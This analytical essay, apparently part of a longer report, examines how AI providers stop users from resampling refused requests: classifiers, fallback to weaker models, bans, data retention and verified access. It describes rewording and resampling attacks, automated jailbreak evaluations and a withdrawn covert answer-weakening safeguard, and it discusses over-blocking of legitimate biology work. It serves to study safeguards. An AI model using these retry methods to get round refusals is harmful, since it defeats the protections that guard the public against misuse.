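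Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. The user can then resample without limit, paying only for computing power, and can modify the model so that it no longer refuses. Sun and colleagues allowed for this by excluding tasks that the attacker's own model could do alone. Defenses against retries on a commercial model therefore matter most for tasks that no freely available model can do, and there are fewer of these as open models improve.

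## When a classifier blocks a request, who has refused?

When a classifier blocks a request, the provider has refused it, even though the model might well have answered. The user may notice little difference from a refusal by the model itself, but the two kinds of refusal cover different requests and differ in how well they withstand retries. Anthropic's fallback system makes them easier to tell apart, because it stops one model from answering and then sends the same request to another.

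### The path of a blocked request

Anthropic introduced automatic fallback with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company still used it for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic described its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that prevent the main model from responding. If a developer's program sends Fable 5.1 a request that the cybersecurity classifier flags, the program receives a normal response rather than an error. The response's stop reason, which shows why the output ended, is "refusal". Other fields name the policy area, such as "cyber", and explain the block in a sentence. If the block comes before any output, the response contains no text from the model.

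When a classifier blocks a request in Claude's apps, the system reruns it on a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry or send it to a weaker model themselves.

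Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves, or their program gets only the refusal. They can use the model Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three models of their choice, which the API tries in order. Anthropic recommends no fallback for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, so those requests stay blocked by default. Bricken and colleagues point out that no setting turns on fallback for a whole account. Every call has to include it, and developers can easily leave it out of a retry button or a request that one AI agent sends to another.

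If a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming to the user, the second model continues from the text so far, so one answer can contain text from two models.

After a handover, the API keeps the conversation on the second model for about an hour. Anthropic does this by storing the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short fingerprint of the conversation so far. Like the cache of refusals described earlier, the system uses a stored result instead of running the first model again, but Anthropic built it to save customers the cost of attempts that would predictably fail. It works only within one organization and only for requests with fallback turned on, so a developer can avoid it by leaving fallback off. In the apps, the model menu stays on the weaker model, but the user can switch back at any time.

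So the person who sent a blocked request often still gets an answer, from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field. Little is lost when the weaker model is nearly as good at the task, as Opus 4.8 is at the 89 coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that a classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials on that benchmark and Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which ran without those classifiers, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. But if only the strongest model can do a task, handing it to a weaker one amounts to a refusal.

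Fallback also gives people with harmless requests less reason to retry, so a larger share of the remaining retries presumably comes from people who want something the weaker model can't or won't provide.

### Telling a block from a model's refusal

Bricken and colleagues tell developers that classifier blocks are distinct from model refusals, although both can return the stop reason "refusal". The category shows which classifier blocked the request. A year earlier, in its 2025 documentation, Anthropic reserved that stop reason for classifiers and listed the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but it planned to use one format for all types of refusal.

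The API still differs in one respect in how it treats a classifier's block and the model's own refusal, because only the block triggers the automatic handover. If Fable 5.1 writes that it can't help, the conversation stays with Fable 5.1, and the user can resample by asking again.

Bricken and colleagues warn that resubmitting the same request after a block "just re-refuses", because the content that set off the classifier is still in the conversation. Anthropic now says, more cautiously, that resubmitting "usually" leads to another refusal. This is more accurate, because a block that came partway through one answer may not recur when the model writes a different one.

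A block can also extend to harmless follow-up questions, because the flagged text stays in the conversation and may set off the classifier again. For this reason, developers following the 2025 documentation had to remove or change the refused message before continuing.

Anthropic gives app users similar advice, saying that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". This helps a biologist whose question merely sounded alarming, but an attacker can just as easily follow the advice to resample with new words. How useful the refusal was then depends on whether the edit removed the danger or only the wording that the classifier recognized.

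### Five tests

A refusal comes from the system, and not just from one sample, if it holds through four kinds of retry: repeating the request, rewording it, starting a new conversation and switching accounts. A fifth test is whether the system gives a reason. Without one, the user can't tell whether the refusal was due to a rule or to chance, and a user who thinks it was chance is likely to try again. Giving a reason doesn't make the refusal harder to get around, though, and may make it easier.

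The table scores each defense on the evidence from earlier sections and from Anthropic's documentation. "Unknown" means that no published result settles the question.

| Defense | Same words | New words | New conversation | New account | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own refusal | No | No | No | No | Sometimes, in the answer |
| Rate limits and charges | No | No | No | No | Does not apply |
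| Seed computed from the text | Yes | No | Only if the earlier text matches | Yes | Same as the model's |
| Shared cache of refusals | Yes, until it expires | No | Only if the earlier text matches | Yes | Unknown |
| The same cache with canonicalization | Yes, until it expires | Trivial changes only | Only if the earlier text matches | Yes | Unknown |
| Agreement among several drafts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Same as the model's |
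| Classifier on the request | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Classifier on the answer | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Account flags and suspensions | Yes, after enough flags | Only if the new words get flagged | Yes, after enough flags | No, unless linkable | A warning, at OpenAI |
| Monitoring across accounts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

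Rate limits and charges fail the first four tests because they make a retry slower or more expensive without refusing it. The seed and the two caches do well in theory, but no provider appears to use them for this purpose. The seed also works reliably only with batch-invariant software.

A classifier on the request comes closest to passing all five. It is weakest against rewording, and the launch of Fable 5 added some evidence on that. An outside partner of Anthropic sent single-message harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. Fable 5 complied with none of them, either as written or with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. That is a good result against known techniques, but it is weaker evidence about someone who keeps adjusting the wording after each block.

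Anthropic's own evaluation was closer to that situation. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive cybersecurity task, and it could restart or rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Many of the tasks were very simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic says it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. The wording suggests that some attacks on the simple tasks succeeded.

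Retrying from a new account may not simply repeat the first attempt either. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is refining its safeguards, partly by considering "account trust signals". If that means established customers get more leeway, an attacker who opens a new account could face a stricter check than before. That would help with the linking problem, since the provider would need to know only that the account is new, not who is behind it.

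In 2025, a blocked request came back without any message, and Anthropic left developers to write their own. Responses now usually name a category as the reason for the refusal, but the field can be empty when no category fits.

### Does the system enforce the model's refusal or replace it?

Some of the defenses in the table build on the model's own refusals. A cache of refusals reapplies the model's first refusal to later attempts. A seed computed from the text makes the model repeat its refusal, and a rule that all drafts must comply blocks the request if any draft refuses. If a model declines a request 99% of the time, these defenses make refusal close to a fixed answer, so they arguably extend the model's refusal from one sample to the whole system.

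Classifiers and account rules start from the provider's policy. They stop a request whether the model would have declined it every time or never.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make a clean comparison because they have the same weights. In its cyber evaluations for the launch, Anthropic turned off the fallback and found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Mythos 5, without those classifiers, was the most capable model Anthropic had tested on such tasks. Both versions learned the same tendencies to refuse, so those can't explain the difference. Anthropic had decided to give this help to vetted partners but not to the public.

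The handover also suggests that the block isn't a refusal on principle. Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic explains that it applied stricter biology classifiers to Opus 5.5 because the model is more capable. Someone who objects to a task on principle doesn't normally suggest a less able colleague. The rule sensibly limits how much skill a stranger can obtain in a dangerous field, but whether the request deserves a refusal is a separate question.

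A classifier also leaves many of the model's own refusals without support. A classifier for chemical weapons, for example, does very little for anyone who hoped that system-level defenses would give weight to a model's own objections. Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on four named areas, plus a general category for other parts of its usage policy, but models refuse many requests outside any such list. Many of the requests that drew mixed responses in Jordan's study were merely controversial, and nothing in the system kept those refusals in place when a user sent the request again.

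The obvious reply is that the model and the classifier both carry out a single decision by Anthropic, which writes the usage policy, trains the model to follow it and trains the classifiers to enforce it. On this view, the model's refusal was always the company's, and the classifier just applies it more reliably. The model and the classifier can even share machinery, since the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the model's own activations.

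Anthropic seems responsible whether the model refuses a request or a classifier blocks it. The company can't blame the model for a refusal that its training produced, or the classifier for a block that its rules require. In either case, a user with a complaint should take it to the company.

But the reply doesn't make the two refusals the same, because Anthropic can change one without changing the other. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier. Anthropic also updated the biology classifier on August 6. Lifting a classifier doesn't remove the model's refusals either. According to the Anthropic system card, Mythos 5 responds to prompts that bear on the usage policy much as earlier Claude models do. So the model can still refuse an approved security firm that gets past the company's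 block, and the firm can then resample.

The probe doesn't close this gap, because it estimates whether an exchange is harmful and not whether the model was about to decline.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more borderline requests from flagged users. This falls between a classifier's block and an ordinary model refusal, because the system flags the user but the model writes the refusal. The user can therefore still resample it.

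For the requests they cover, classifiers mostly replace the model's refusal with the provider's. If both the model and the provider would refuse a request, the refusal is harder to get around than the model's alone. The classifier also blocks requests that the provider prohibits but the model would answer. If only the model would refuse, users can still get around its refusal by resampling.

### The safeguard that users could not see

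For two days in June 2026, Anthropic had a safeguard on Fable 5 that was meant to make its answers to some requests less effective, without blocking the requests or telling users it had intervened. It covered work on developing frontier language models, such as building the pipelines and hardware used to train them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model.

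The passage named three ways the system could do this: change the prompt before the model received it, apply steering vectors (sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction), or use a small amount of extra training to alter the model's behavior. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Bricken and colleagues' guide for developers, published the same day, listed three areas in which classifiers block requests. It did not include this one, because these requests were not blocked.

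Researchers and developers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) summed up the common complaint as being that a tool should do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Some critics also objected to the rule itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same research. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

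Anthropic reversed the decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation. Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. A visible safeguard would have taken time because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. On June 11, Anthropic rewrote the system card to match and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

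Anthropic was right about the advantage of hiding the safeguard. Users resample after they see a refusal. Someone who gets a mediocre answer may assume that the model isn't very good at the task and give up after one attempt. A hidden safeguard also withholds the feedback that visible blocks give attackers about which wordings fail. The simulations by Sun and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from such feedback.

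It does so by giving up the fifth test entirely, and there is a good case that the result isn't a refusal. Someone who agrees to a job and then quietly does it badly takes away the other person's chance to argue, rephrase or go elsewhere, which an open refusal would have left them. A researcher flagged by mistake would have had no notice to appeal, and could have spent a week building on a deliberately weakened answer. "Very few false positives" is also hard to check from outside when people don't know that they have received one.

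The damage also extends beyond the flagged requests. Anthropic estimated that 3,000 requests in ten million would have received a weakened answer. But everyone working on machine-learning infrastructure would have had to wonder whether each poor answer had been weakened, even though the great majority would have been poor for ordinary reasons.

In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the policy publicly before anyone caught it, though in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It kept secret only whether the policy had been applied to a particular request. Providers keep other things secret for similar reasons, such as how many flags lead to a suspension, but a suspended user knows about the suspension.

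During development, Anthropic interviewed Claude models about the hidden safeguards, and Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Early prototypes of the safeguards had also caused repeated reasoning failures with signs of apparent distress, although the launched version did not increase those signs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 prefers the visible version but still expresses some concerns about it. It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements, and according to the same system card, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers not to take its self-reports at face value. Still, the interviews count against the idea that training, classifiers and policy always express a single decision, since a model that Anthropic had trained objected to one of the company's safeguards when asked about it.

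Once the safeguard was visible, attackers could again tell when they had triggered it. The change would also bring ordinary users more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, a company spokesperson told Goldman. By September, Anthropic was charging for blocks in this category even when the model had written nothing, so a user who probes the safeguard now at least pays for each attempt.

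## What do these defenses cost users, researchers and providers?

The main drawback of these defenses is that they block legitimate work, mostly by people in biology, medicine and computer security. Monitoring also requires records of conversations that some customers need to keep private. The defenses make it harder for outside researchers to study the models, because a careful test of refusals looks much like an attack.

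### Who gets the false positives

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes sessions in which the classifier was right. It also counts any session with at least one fallback, so the share of requests affected can be much lower. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

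An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a small group, as with the virologist's false flags. If 2% of sessions involved biology and all of them ran into a block, while only 1% of other sessions did, the overall share would be about 3%, well within Anthropic's figure. The real launch may have been similar, since Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5 to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry.

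A small, unreviewed outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that the classifier blocked questions very unevenly. The testers gave Fable 5 fifteen questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
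| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the biology questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is too large for that. The lack of blocks in computer security may be due to the type of question, because Anthropic designed its cyber classifiers to stop offensive tasks and an exam only tests knowledge. In this setup, a block returned an error, which the testers warn can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

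*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, saw refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

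Even a low rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a long task, just as an attacker's small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. An AI agent that makes 200 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrongful block, has an 18% chance of at least one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Harmless requests can also set off a classifier for reasons unrelated to their subject. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic warns developers that its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may react to encoded data, long and complicated system prompts, and git commit hashes (strings of characters that identify versions of a program's code). These can resemble the ways attackers disguise harmful requests. Anthropic advises developers to avoid such content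 where they can, but a lot of ordinary programming involves it.

### Narrower classifiers since August

Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and gives clinicians more help.

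Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The overall 85% drop in fallbacks could have happened without any improvement for these researchers. For example, if they accounted for 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the change, all 10 could be among the 15 that remain.

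Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than many of the people affected would. It counts only blocks on content outside the classifier's scope, which includes dual-use research that could serve good or harmful ends. If the classifier blocks a vaccine developer's question about how to grow a virus, the block counts as correct even though the work is legitimate. If the company uses the same definition in its billing rules, that would help explain why it finds so few false positives in biology, one of the categories in which it charges for blocks.

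The August announcement gives no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one. Anthropic says it verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but without miss rates, outsiders can't judge whether the change made the system easier to get around.

Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced blocks further. In early testing across three of Anthropic's products, it had about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1, Help Net Security reports. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. This fits Anthropic's warning that people who used Fable 5 or 5.1 for security work should expect high fallback rates. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added little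 or no protection.

### Mistaken bans

A wrongful block denies a user one answer, or a better version of it. A mistaken ban also takes away help with everything else. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and granted 42,000 appeals, which puts the rough minimum share of mistaken bans at about 0.4%. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. Anthropic's figures don't show how long people waited to get their accounts back.

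Users can also contest individual flags. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, an Anthropic statement to developers from ClaudeDevs, lists a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps and an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers, which helps future users more than someone who needs the answer today.

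Some bans are hard to call right or wrong even after an investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of researchers it had caught using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) recounts one from May. A user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for genetically altering the chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which can hide a user's location.

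Anthropic didn't know whether the researchers it blocked meant harm, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide). It blocked them because they combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. In the chikungunya case, the suspicious behavior included retrying after a refusal, but a scientist who thought the refusal was a mistake might also have tried another model.

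A scientist wrongly suspected in a case like this could lose more than an account, because Anthropic shared its findings with governments and industry partners. It didn't name the scientists publicly, since exposure could have harmed legitimate research. Anthropic also limited some suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. That seems better than a ban when intent is unclear, because it keeps the most capable models from guilty users while leaving innocent users a useful service.

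### What monitoring retains

A provider can't recognize repeated attempts without a record of earlier ones. Some businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, which require the provider to discard prompts and answers after processing them, so no such record exists. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it stopped offering those terms by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists Best-of-N jailbreaking as one of the reasons, because the attempts stand out only when a monitor can analyze them together.

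The policy covers the Fable and Mythos models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

Anthropic automatically deletes the prompts and answers after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, none of its employees can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic said at launch that it wouldn't train new models on this data. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models affected, describes 30 days as a minimum, so it may not be a firm upper limit.

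How much data a provider needs to keep depends on which retries it wants to catch. To catch word-for-word repeats, it could store only a hash of each request, which is hard to turn back into text. To catch reworded requests, it needs the text or an embedding, and both reveal more. Even a full record misses some slow attacks if it goes back only 30 days. If an attacker spreads attempts evenly over six months and never triggers a flag, that record holds only about a sixth of them at any one time.

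Many companies, especially in regulated industries, struggled to accept the new policy. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative designed with more than 100 customers. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but it will send any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee will have to read the conversations. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

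This arrangement should work well against a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them too. It is weaker if the people who receive the flags are involved in the misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases starting in the fall of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic doesn't store the conversations, so it can't search them for retries spread out over time.

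### Testing from outside

Researchers also resample, because it is the direct way to measure how consistently a model refuses. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a model complying with one request is below 0.1% per attempt, a researcher needs about 3,000 refusals in a row. An account that sends 3,000 forbidden requests looks like an attacker's. If the provider suspended it after five refusals, the researcher could conclude only that the chance was below about 45%.

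Other defenses let the test continue but change what it measures. A cache of refusals would return the first refusal 3,000 times, so an inconsistent model would look perfectly consistent. An input classifier blocks the request before it reaches the model, so the researcher measures the classifier instead.

Fallback also means that an answer may come from a different model. Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. These problems affected ordinary tests of ability too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index and refused about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's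 private questions for 30 days.

The article concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. For most users, though, the product is the model with its safeguards, so a score that includes fallbacks describes it fairly. Evidence about the model's own refusals is harder to do without, because those refusals are the remaining protection when a classifier misses a request, and approved customers may use the same model with some of the classifiers removed.

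One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a provider's promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith. Researchers studying resampling would also need access to the model without caches or classifiers, or at least a label on each refusal showing which component produced it. Because attackers could claim to be researchers, the provider would have to vet applicants, which would let it choose who examines its products.

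Anthropic has adopted parts of this. Its API labels many blocks with a category, and its bounty program gives participants access for authorized testing. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a program through HackerOne for researchers who find cyber jailbreaks in the model. In the announcement, Anthropic promises to review submissions but doesn't mention protection from bans. Three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. As described, none of these arrangements clearly entitles an uninvited researcher to send the same forbidden request thousands of times.

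### Verified access

Providers can reduce the burden on biologists and security workers by verifying them and relaxing the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such programs, and OpenAI describes its own in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

| Program | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Users with a legitimate defensive purpose | Fewer cyber restrictions on some Opus models; organizations can also apply for Mythos | Opus 5.5 is not included |
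| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organizations that do legitimate life-science research | Anthropic's most capable models, with more permissive biology safeguards | Internal research and development only |
| OpenAI's special access program | Select institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | OpenAI reviews governance and safety first |

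When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to enroll only a few life-science researchers, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on. By November it had expanded both programs, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

Sun and colleagues found that a provider has to block far fewer legitimate requests when verification lets it recognize legitimate customers. The provider can then be stricter with unverified users, but some of them also do legitimate work. They may include students, independent researchers, small laboratories without a formal biosafety program, and scientists in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some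 researchers with beneficial aims, and its program helps only those whose institutions qualify.

Checking who users are also doesn't settle what they intend. The user in the chikungunya case was affiliated with a research institute, and Anthropic still couldn't decide whether the project was benign. A provider that verifies users has to make that judgment before seeing most of their requests. Approving the wrong person then matters more, because an approved user may face only the model's own refusals. Approved accounts are also more valuable to thieves. In explaining its enterprise safeguards, Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials.

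Companies on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without being verified for the cyber program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. A restricted product like this gives defenders some of the model's skill without letting them ask it for anything they like. It doesn't help biologists, or security testers whose job is to write exploits.

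### Delay, and text that nobody can recall

A provider that uses an output classifier must either make users wait or show them text it may later want to withdraw. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. If the provider streams a 1,000-token answer, the user can start reading almost at once. If the provider holds the answer back until a classifier has approved all of it, the user waits 20 seconds plus the time for the check.

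When a provider streams answers, some harmful text will reach users before the classifier reacts, as happened in 1.17% of attempts in Anthropic's 2025 test. If every retry independently had that chance, a user would have a 50% chance of seeing some harmful text within 59 attempts, even if the classifier stopped every answer. The excerpt might be too short to be useful, but the provider couldn't take it back.

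A provider could compromise by showing the answer with a short delay, always holding back the latest 100 tokens. In this example, the user would wait about two seconds longer, and the provider could discard up to 100 unseen tokens if a classifier flagged the answer. The provider could also impose the full wait only on suspicious users, as OpenAI may do for flagged users of its developer interface. Most users would then notice no delay, but those flagged by mistake would get slower service as well as any wrongful blocks.

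For an AI agent, the irreversible step is often an action, such as sending an email. Checking actions adds less delay than holding back everything the agent writes, but each check has to come before the action.

### What providers pay

Computing power is probably one of the smaller costs for Anthropic, which estimates that its newest published classifier system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model. Staff and time matter more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It later said it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. The Stack reported that the retention policy also put off some enterprise customers.

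Anthropic could have avoided many of the early false positives by releasing Fable 5 later, but it says that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It instead blocked almost all biology at first, which let it start selling the model to everyone else while biologists had to use a weaker one.
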